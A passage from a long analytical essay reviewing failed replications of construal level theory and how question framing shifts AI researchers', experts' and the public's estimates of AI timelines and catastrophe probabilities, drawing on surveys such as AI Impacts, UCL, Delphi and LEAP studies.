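### Do people think of unlikely events more abstractly?

Most tests of the theory have examined the opposite link, whether distance makes people think more abstractly. For probability, the original evidence comes from seven experiments by Wakslak and colleagues in 2006. In one, 95 students at New York University imagined four situations, including a camping trip and a yard sale, and sorted 37 or 38 related objects into groups. Some students were given a forecast with a 95% chance of sunshine, so the trip would almost certainly go ahead, and others were given one with a 95% chance of rain. Students who expected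 the events not to happen sorted the objects into fewer, broader groups, which the researchers took as a sign of more abstract thinking.

Sofia Calderon and three colleagues in Sweden reran two of the seven experiments in 2020, one with the original materials and the other with very similar ones. They found no significant link in either between how likely an event was and how abstractly people thought about it. Vrablicz then repeated the sorting experiment and did not find the effect either. A second study tested whether people think more abstractly about an event when someone lowers its probability than when someone raises it, and did not find this either.

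Vrablicz also showed that there had been little evidence to begin with. In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies, that combined 310 measurements of the effects of psychological distance. Only eight came from experiments that varied probability, and seven of those came from the 2006 paper. Those seven experiments had 43 participants on average. An experiment that small is likely to detect an effect only if the effect is large.

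### The 78-laboratory test

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, ran a much larger test in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. They registered their analysis before collecting the data. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance. All four used the same questionnaire, which offers a concrete and an abstract description of each activity. For locking a door, the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of abstract choices.

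The experiment on time copied a 1998 study with 32 participants, who imagined doing the activities either tomorrow or next year. The one on space copied a 2006 study with 68 participants. No suitable studies existed for likelihood or social distance, so the researchers adapted these designs. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who would move house only if a job application succeeded, and the friend put the chance of that at either 95% or 5%. For social distance, they imagined another person doing the activities.

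The table gives the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. With a *d* of 0.92, a random person from the distant group would score higher than a random person from the close group about 74% of the time. With a *d* of 0.08, this would happen about 52% of the time.

| Kind of distance | Close and distant versions | Average abstract choices, close and distant | *d* in 2025 | *d* in the original |
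|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow, next year | 9.09 and 9.41 out of 19 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | home city, faraway city | 8.31 and 8.41 out of 13 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance, 5% chance | 4.53 and 4.62 out of 9 | 0.03 | no original |
| Social | similar person, different person | 10.60 and 9.28 out of 25 | −0.27 | no original |

Distance in time was the only kind of distance with an effect in the predicted direction that chance could not easily explain, and its range of plausible values started at just 0.003. For likelihood, the kind of distance closest to AI risk, the range was −0.05 to 0.11. The typical earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had about 70 participants and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.68 or more. Detecting an effect of 0.08 would take nearly 5,000 participants.

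The social result was the opposite of the one predicted because of a flaw in the questionnaire. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, imagined either Hannah, aged 26, who shared her interests, or Paul, aged 44, who did not. Participants chose more abstract descriptions for the person who was like them. But when 302 other people compared each pair of descriptions, they rated the abstract one as clearly more positive, with an average *d* of 0.75. Participants seem to have chosen flattering descriptions for people like themselves, which looked like abstract thinking. After Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how positive each option sounded, the effect went from −0.27 to 0.006. The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and left the other two at about 0.03.

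### The defence of the theory

A reply in the same journal, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to how the laboratories ran the study. It argues that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the questionnaire's language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the descriptions of distance were confusing, were weak, or also differed in how positive they sounded. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment, both of which show an effect of time.

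Some of these objections have little force against the published results. About 17% of participants failed a question about what they had read, but excluding them hardly changed the estimates. If bad translations were hiding a real effect in some places, one would expect the effects to differ by country or language, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign of this.

The complaint about weak descriptions is harder to settle. When people rated how close or distant each situation felt, the difference between the 95% and 5% chances was very large (*d* = 1.98). But the raters came from a different one of the four experiments and saw only a short description, so their ratings do not prove that participants felt the distance while filling in the questionnaire. The questionnaire also covers only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between why and how. Calderon and colleagues accept this, and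 mention newer work in which a modified version produced larger and more reliable effects of time.

Time may well have a small effect on abstraction, which a better questionnaire would measure more clearly. But the reply's new evidence is about time, so it gives little support to the claim that people think about unlikely events more abstractly.

### The literature as a whole

A single replication can be unlucky in its choice of study, so the rest of the literature matters too. Soderberg and colleagues concluded in 2015 that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. According to Calderon and colleagues, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in a 2024 preprint and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave the others unpublished. After the correction, the effect was close to zero.

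They also found far more positive results than studies of that size should produce. If each of 100 studies has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, about 30 should detect it. If 90 of 100 published studies report success, many failures must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have analysed their data in ways that favoured the result they wanted.

The size of the correction is disputed. Maier and colleagues' method averages over several statistical models, including some that assume no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this can pull the estimate towards zero twice, so a result near zero does not show that the true effect is zero. Replication Index makes this criticism despite having already found no credible evidence for the theory in *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022). That piece also predicted, before the laboratories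 collected any data, that the multi-lab effects would be below 0.2. Every effect in the direction the theory predicts was below that threshold.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies instead of applying statistical corrections. Each replication had two and a half times as many people as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation of less than 0.10, equivalent to a *d* of at most about 0.2.

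Because the researchers chose the studies at random, their result is a base rate for other findings in this literature. The rule that gave 2% for a diplomatic break after 48 years without one gives a 2/22, or about 9%, chance that the next randomly chosen study would replicate. The 2009 experiments on probability might be better than the average study, but someone who knew only that they belonged to this literature should not expect them to replicate.

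### The half of the theory that matters for AI

The multi-lab study and Calderon's 2020 experiments tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. The argument about AI surveys depends on the reverse claim, that thinking abstractly makes events seem unlikely. Failure to find the first effect does not refute the second.

However, the failures remove much of the reason for expecting the effect. According to the theory, abstract thinking makes something feel distant because people have learned that distance and abstraction go together. If people hardly think more abstractly about next year than about tomorrow, or about a 5% chance than about a 95% chance, it is unclear how they could have learned that association. The 2009 finding could still be true, but it would need a new explanation.

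Nobody appears to have published a large, direct replication of the 2009 experiments. The closest work is *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood* (Lermer et al., 2016), in which a different team ran experiments on judgments of risk and got results in the same direction.

A direct test would be fairly cheap, because researchers can change how abstractly people think, at least for a few minutes. When Calderon and colleagues tested their questionnaire, they asked people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, and this changed scores by a *d* of 1.42, far more than any kind of distance did. Researchers could randomly assign people to write about either why or how people do everyday things, then ask everyone the same question about AI catastrophe. With about 800 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Researchers would also have to ask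 some people for the probability that no catastrophe happens, to see whether abstract thinking lowers that estimate as well.

### Concreteness without construal levels

Concrete questions could raise estimates even if construal level theory were entirely wrong. The doctors who saw a longer list of diagnoses gave a higher total probability because they had more possibilities to consider, whether or not they felt closer to appendicitis. Unpacking depends on which possibilities the question mentions, and none of the failed replications bears on it.

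Abstract thinking can also lower probability estimates by making events harder to imagine. Vrablicz describes two studies from the 1980s by the psychologist Steven Sherman and colleagues. In one, people who read a detailed description of a future event thought it more likely than people who read an abstract description. In the other, people gave higher estimates of their chance of catching a disease when the symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches than when they were disorientation and a malfunctioning nervous system. Vrablicz cites these results in support of construal level theory, but ease of imagining is a simpler explanation that fits them equally well, since nearly everyone has had a headache and few people know what a malfunctioning nervous system feels like.

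Construal level theory and the ease-of-imagining account make different predictions when a description is concrete but strange. Suppose an AI scenario specifies the exact protein that a machine-designed microbe uses to get past the immune system. Construal level theory implies that such a concrete description should make the catastrophe feel closer and more likely. If ease of imagining matters instead, the detail might lower the estimate of a reader who can't picture such a microbe and raise the estimate of a biologist who can. Sloman's finding that unpacking an event into atypical examples can reduce its judged probability fits the ease-of-imagining account better.

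The precautions survey designers need also depend on which explanation is right. If frame of mind matters, earlier questions could change the answer to the one about AI even when they are unrelated to it, so researchers should vary their order. If only unpacking and ease of imagining matter, an unrelated warm-up is harmless, and researchers should instead check which routes to catastrophe and which images the question itself presents.

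## How AI experts' answers change with the question

Earlier questions seem to affect how AI experts answer later ones. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey team expected wording to matter, so it randomly assigned respondents to different versions of many questions. A large gap between two groups' answers is therefore almost certainly due to the question and not the people.

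### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked 1,714 researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked a separate group of 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

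An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The experts' date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than their date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Before the main question, researchers in the occupations group estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Researchers in the tasks group weren't asked to do this, but were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The team doesn't know what caused the gap. From testing the questions, it suspected that people might think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work, or might ignore the instruction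 about feasibility when asked about jobs.

Asking about specific jobs could explain why the occupations date is later. All occupations are automated only when machines can do the last and hardest job. Someone asked about "every task" may think of typical tasks and forget the hardest ones, but someone who has just dated the last job to be automated will probably not give an earlier date for all jobs. Most of the jobs that researchers named were not manual. The largest groups were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in science (77), which is weak evidence against the idea that physical work explains the gap.

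If this is right, concrete examples lowered the estimate here for the same reason that a list of car faults or diagnoses raised it. Both remind people of parts they had overlooked. People underestimate the chance of an "or" event when they overlook a cause, and overestimate the chance of an "and" event when they overlook a requirement. On that view, 2116 might be the more considered answer. But we can't tell from the survey, because the definition, the instruction about science and the earlier questions all differed at once. Asking the tasks group about the four jobs as well would have been a cleaner test.

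The earlier date, for tasks, has become much better known. Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cite the survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Six reported only the date for tasks, one reported both dates, and none reported only the date for occupations. Adamczewski proposed pooling the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single result would stop readers from choosing the date they prefer, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might say experts have no stable opinion on the matter.

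### Asking for a year or for a probability

The team also varied the form of every question about timing. Half of the researchers were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated a probability for each. For all tasks, a 50% chance was 17 years away in answers to the first version and 34 years away in answers to the second. Fixing the years also led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

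The published dates combine both versions after some curve-fitting. Adamczewski reports the medians of the answers researchers typed, which show both wording effects together.

| Event | Years until a given chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

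The effect also appears in questions about a single familiar job. Researchers asked to estimate the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Of those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

The team does not know which version is more accurate and gives them equal weight. The answers may differ because asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do every job can write 5% for each of three periods, but has no natural way to express that doubt when asked for a year.

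The survey also gave a third estimate, based on past progress. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. However, each researcher judged only one area, and the projection assumes that progress won't speed up.

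### Three questions about extinction

Each researcher also received one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and included "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports how the rest of the wording varied and how researchers answered.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Researchers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
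|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The incoherent medians of 5% and 10% make the two sets of answers look further apart than they are. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. The share giving at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, just enough to move the median. The mean rose by about a fifth, which is probably too much to be chance.

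Adding the deadline lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Either researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

Nearly everyone also answered another question, which shows a larger effect. Researchers had to assume that machines able to do every task would exist, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, whereas largely the same people gave means of 14% to 19% for extinction or disempowerment. If anything, the 9% should be the higher figure, because the question assumes very powerful AI and covers other extremely bad outcomes too. Support theory would predict the lower mean, because this question also listed four better outcomes. But in 2022 the mean for the worst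 outcome was 14%, much closer to the answers about extinction, so the size of the effect is not stable.

In a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers, the median estimate for the "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That 36% is hard to compare with a median of 5%, because people may disagree about whether a 5% chance is plausible.

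### Why the dates moved more than the 5%

The dates for human-level AI differed by decades between versions, while three of the four medians for extinction were 5%. The team varied the timing questions much more, so this doesn't show that researchers have firmer views about extinction than about timing. The timing versions differed in what people had to fill in, and one put five other questions first. The three extinction questions differ by a few words, and all ask for a percentage. The team never tried the "1 in X" format that lowered graduates' estimates from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

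Differences between answers also look larger as dates than as probabilities. Researchers asked for the chance that machines would do every task within 20 years gave a median of 30%, while those given a probability and asked for a date put the 50% chance at 20 years. Expressed as dates for a 50% chance, the two answers are 40 years and 20 years. When a person's probability rises slowly over time, a small change in it moves the 50% date by decades, and that date can be any number of years away.

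Grace (2025), who leads the surveys, disputes in *FAQ* the suggestion that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many researchers gave figures well above 10%, which can't all be failed attempts to write tiny numbers. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not.

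Her last point is the most convincing, since people who think about a subject for years have probably come across other small risks to compare it with. Her first point is weaker, because the graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, but at least half of them chose higher figures before the odds format lowered their answers. AI researchers work with numbers every day, so the format may affect their answers less, but nobody appears to have tested this.

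The 2023 answers are the most recent that AI Impacts has published. It ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they were not on the AI Impacts blog by January 2026 and do not appear to have come out since. The forecast dates in particular are therefore old, and events have already overtaken some of the nearer ones.

### Asking what worries researchers most

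Some researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey objected to being asked for a probability of extinction at all. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions. He thought that asking people to assume human-level AI would produce alarming results whatever they answered, and that few respondents would analyze the risk carefully.

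A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each reply to as many as three.

Only 3.4% of the replies, or about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Aligning or controlling AI came up in 4.0% of replies, superintelligent or sentient AI in 2.0%, and people losing their power to act in 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these last three categories account for at most about 10% of replies.

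O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its value because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

However, open questions can also bias answers. People filling in an empty box may overlook possibilities that nobody has mentioned, as the students with an incomplete fault tree did. They may therefore give extinction too little attention, while people whose question mentions it may give it too much.

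The categories also hide some catastrophic worries. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular case. A reply such as "It's a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands" could refer to fake videos or to an engineered virus. Karanam also warns that the 3% is an incomplete measure, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

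The findings of the two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The scenario in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh by the share choosing "extreme". Researchers in both surveys therefore ranked everyday harms above a loss of control, and extinction became the headline only because they were asked for its probability.

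Grace had already answered most of these criticisms by the time the UCL paper came out. She argued that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and that her survey disproved a common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also thought her survey's methods were stronger than the UCL survey's. About 15% of the researchers she contacted took part, compared with 4% for the UCL survey. The UCL team puts its own response rate at 7.6%, because it counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, not just the 4,260 whose answers it used.

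Grace also denied that worried researchers had inflated the result by taking part more often. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the 5%, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the question, because people who have barely thought about a subject are the most likely to make up a number when asked for one.

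### Twenty-four risks, one at a time

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave one probability of catastrophe from AI as a whole or from a loss of control. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 24 risks separately. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The 272 experts took part between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk.

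For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and human rights. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of being catastrophic if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figures were for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralisation of power (18.0%). The chance stayed above 5% for all 24 risks even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take sensible, affordable precautions.

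The study did not ask for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes would happen. If the 24 risks were independent, and each had only the minimum of 10% or 5%, the chance would be

1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 89%.

If the risks overlapped as much as possible, so that the less likely ones could happen only together with the most likely one, the chance of any catastrophe would be 21.5%. It can't be lower, because that is the chance of the most likely one alone.

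Both ends of this range are hard to believe. An 89% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is far above what almost any expert says when asked directly. The individual probabilities add up to at least 210%, so the experts expect an average of at least 2.1 of the 24 risks to become catastrophic, whether or not the risks are independent. For the low end of 21.5% to be right, an average of about ten risks would have to become catastrophic whenever one does (2.1 / 0.215).

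The categories overlap a good deal. If a company rushed out a model that helped terrorists make a virus, the deaths could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons, competition between developers and failures of governance. Saeri and colleagues say that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, and warn readers not to conclude that at least one is very likely. But the 24 answers don't show how much the experts thought the risks overlapped. Asking them for the chance of a catastrophe from any of the risks would have shown this, and would also have directly tested support theory.

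The $100 billion threshold for losses may also have raised the figures. That is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and an expert who thought AI would never kill a million people could still expect it to cause that much damage through fraud or economic disruption. The five levels may have raised them too, because an expert with no firm view could easily put a few points on each, and even five points on "catastrophic" is a 5% chance. The panel might also be unusually worried, because many of its members specialise in AI risk and some had nominated themselves.

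The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, this time from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, as expected from the ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, but only twentieth in expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field more noticeable, or may care about things that the severity scale leaves out.

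### The same panel, two sizes of disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers a new set of questions every few weeks or months. In the ninth set, in May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI disasters of two very different sizes.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for a smaller and a larger disaster. The smaller is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often imagined errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. The larger is a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive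 die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and one in which it progresses so fast that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% forecasts assume different scenarios, and a world with much more capable AI may well be more dangerous, so the difference between them is not a framing effect. The AI experts in the institute's 2022 tournament gave the same kind of event a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming either scenario, slightly more than the LEAP experts gave assuming rapid progress. The panels had different members and answered about four years apart, so it is unclear why their estimates differ.

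The Delphi results look high next to LEAP's figures for the smaller disaster. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (62% × 25%). The Delphi experts gave at least 21.5% for a catastrophe by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The financial threshold was the same, and the Delphi study also counted gradual harms and damage to democracy, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the LEAP panel judged a single event while the Delphi panel judged 24 risks in turn, and the results differ in the direction support theory predicts.

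### Twenty-three per cent of what?

Combining LEAP's 2% and 10% into one estimate requires the probabilities of slow and rapid progress. The panel's first survey seemed to provide them. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with moderate progress making up the rest.

The experts were asked to predict what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The question came with three and a half pages of instructions and scenarios. Critics pointed out that the experts had predicted shares of votes, which are different from probabilities. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has an 85% chance of winning.

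Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing it is 20% × 90% + 80% × 10% = 26%, which is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it planned to. If it used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 10%, the more likely share. An expert who believed 20% could therefore reasonably write 20%, 26% or 10%, depending on how they understood the question. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

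The institute defended the question by saying that it could score the answers in 2030, which is impossible when experts give only their own opinion of a vaguely defined future. It also thought the whole panel's judgment was worth predicting. But it accepted that it had described the result wrongly, and had corrected the report by early December 2025. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

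The correction made the report accurate, but it couldn't show how each expert had read the question, so the 23% is still hard to interpret. The critics suggested asking first for the expert's own probability, which would show what the expert believed, and then for a prediction of the panel's vote, which could be scored.

Another objection was that the panel's lowest option was slow progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots make coffee in some homes. One critic thought this was very optimistic for a lowest option and might push all the answers upwards. Some panel members, however, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The institute replied that "best match" also covered futures slower or faster than those described. Even so, two experts who chose the same scenario may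 have disagreed about what AI could do when they answered.

### Giving experts something to read

All of these studies changed the question. Severin Field changed what experts had read just before answering. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", then read a short text and rated the statements again. The survey software chose one of four texts at random:

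- the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of why advanced AI may be hard to control
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of several new technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a news article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the comparison

People were slightly more concerned about AI risk after reading the texts, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. Some objected to the storytelling and to the extrapolation from trends. One wrote that their text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

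Field thinks people may not have changed their answers because they already have settled views of AI, as either a tool they can control or an agent they can't. This fits the collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters, who hardly changed their minds after weeks of discussion. But the experiment was too small to show that this is the reason. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.85 or more, which is larger than most effects psychologists expect from reading a page or two.

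Before reading any text, about 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and that newspapers make it sound like 50% could consistently agree with both statements, but a survey with only one of them would have made this person look either dismissive or concerned. Field did not ask for probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether reading a vivid scenario would move an expert's estimate from, say, 5% to 10%.

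## How concrete material changes the public's judgments

The experts in Field's experiment hardly changed their views after reading a few pages about AI. Most members of the public have thought less about the subject, so a vivid story might change their answers more. But researchers who test this measure different things, and often call all of them "concern":

- Estimated probability is how likely a person thinks an event is.
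- Felt closeness, the opposite of psychological distance, is how easily they can picture the event affecting their own life.
- Worry is how much the event troubles them.
- Support for action is whether they would back a law, a budget or a candidate in order to prevent it.

A person who puts 1% on extinction may want strict rules because so much is at stake, while someone who puts 30% on it may do nothing because they can't see what would help. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title overstates the result, since a voter can care about AI and still have two more pressing problems. "Likely" is also vague, and people's estimates of extinction can depend heavily on the answer format.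 But the poll suggests that persuading more people that extinction is likely would not be enough to make AI an election issue.

### Stories about one's own life

The most careful recent test of concreteness, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is about policies going wrong, not AI catastrophe. It introduces a system that helps people write a story about their own life after such a failure. Participants first answer questions about their routines. A language model then writes an opening scene set in the participant's own day, predicts how the event would affect them and turns this into a plot. The participant continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

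Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two experiments, assigning people to groups at random and registering their main analyses in advance. One, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. Some used the system to write about a specialist's appointment that was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Others read a professionally written story about a girl who recovered from cancer thanks to an immune therapy. A third group used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The other experiment, on a cyberattack on satellites, had 894 participants, and its reading group saw a scenario from a NATO workshop.

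As with the 78-laboratory test, the table gives the results as *d*. Here, *d* measures how far the people who wrote about the policy scored above the other two groups.

| Topic | Measure | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Felt closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Support for action | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | Felt closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
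| Satellite security | Support for action | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was nearly the same for both topics. A difference of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person who wrote a story would feel closer to the issue than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time. Support for action rose substantially for satellites but hardly at all for science funding.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes. Writing a story raised support by 0.32 compared with reading one among people who knew little about science funding, but had no effect among those who knew more. The researchers had also replaced two rather weak questions about support with seven better ones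 for the satellite study, so some of the difference may come from measurement. One of the weak questions asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which gets less than 1%. Writers answered 19% on average and readers 17%.

The comparison between writers and readers is also cleaner for satellites than for science. In the science study, readers saw a story about a cure while writers imagined going without care, so the two groups differed in more than how personal their material was.

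Neither experiment measured estimated probability. The closeness questions measured whether people could imagine the effects and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. Someone can clearly picture how a satellite attack would disrupt their day and still think it will never happen. Some participants did learn things that could reasonably change their minds. About a third of the favourable comments in the satellite study were about everyday services, such as card payments, that people hadn't known depended on satellites. A story can evidently remind people of consequences they had overlooked, much as a complete fault tree reminds them of causes.

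### Details that people can picture and dispute

In the science study, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints from participants. It helped some people imagine what a funding cut would mean. Others thought nobody with a serious illness would wait that long, or accepted the wait but did not believe that funding cuts had caused it. A vaguer story about "long delays" would have been harder to picture, but it would have given participants fewer details to reject.

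Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite study, accounting for 29 of 78 substantive criticisms. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet support for action rose most in this experiment, so the doubts did not stop the stories from raising support on average.

In the Istanbul experiment, mentioning a Soviet invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely. But a detail that seems wrong gives people a reason to dismiss the whole story, which would often be a mistake too. If a story about funding cuts said a patient waited 14 months and the true wait were six, the cuts could still harm patients. Similarly, a reader who finds an engineered virus in 2041 far-fetched has good reason to doubt that scenario, but only weak reason to lower their estimate of extinction by any route.

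Personal stories also sometimes failed to direct attention to the policy. In the science study, about 13% of the criticisms came from people who said they had thought about their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. In the satellite study, about 17% of the criticisms were about stories that described the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how better security could prevent it. A concrete story about AI could likewise make readers feel personally threatened without making any particular law seem useful.

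### The Harvard event

*The As-If Machine* experiments measured closeness and support but not probability. The Harvard audience with the high starting estimates gave probabilities before and after an event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

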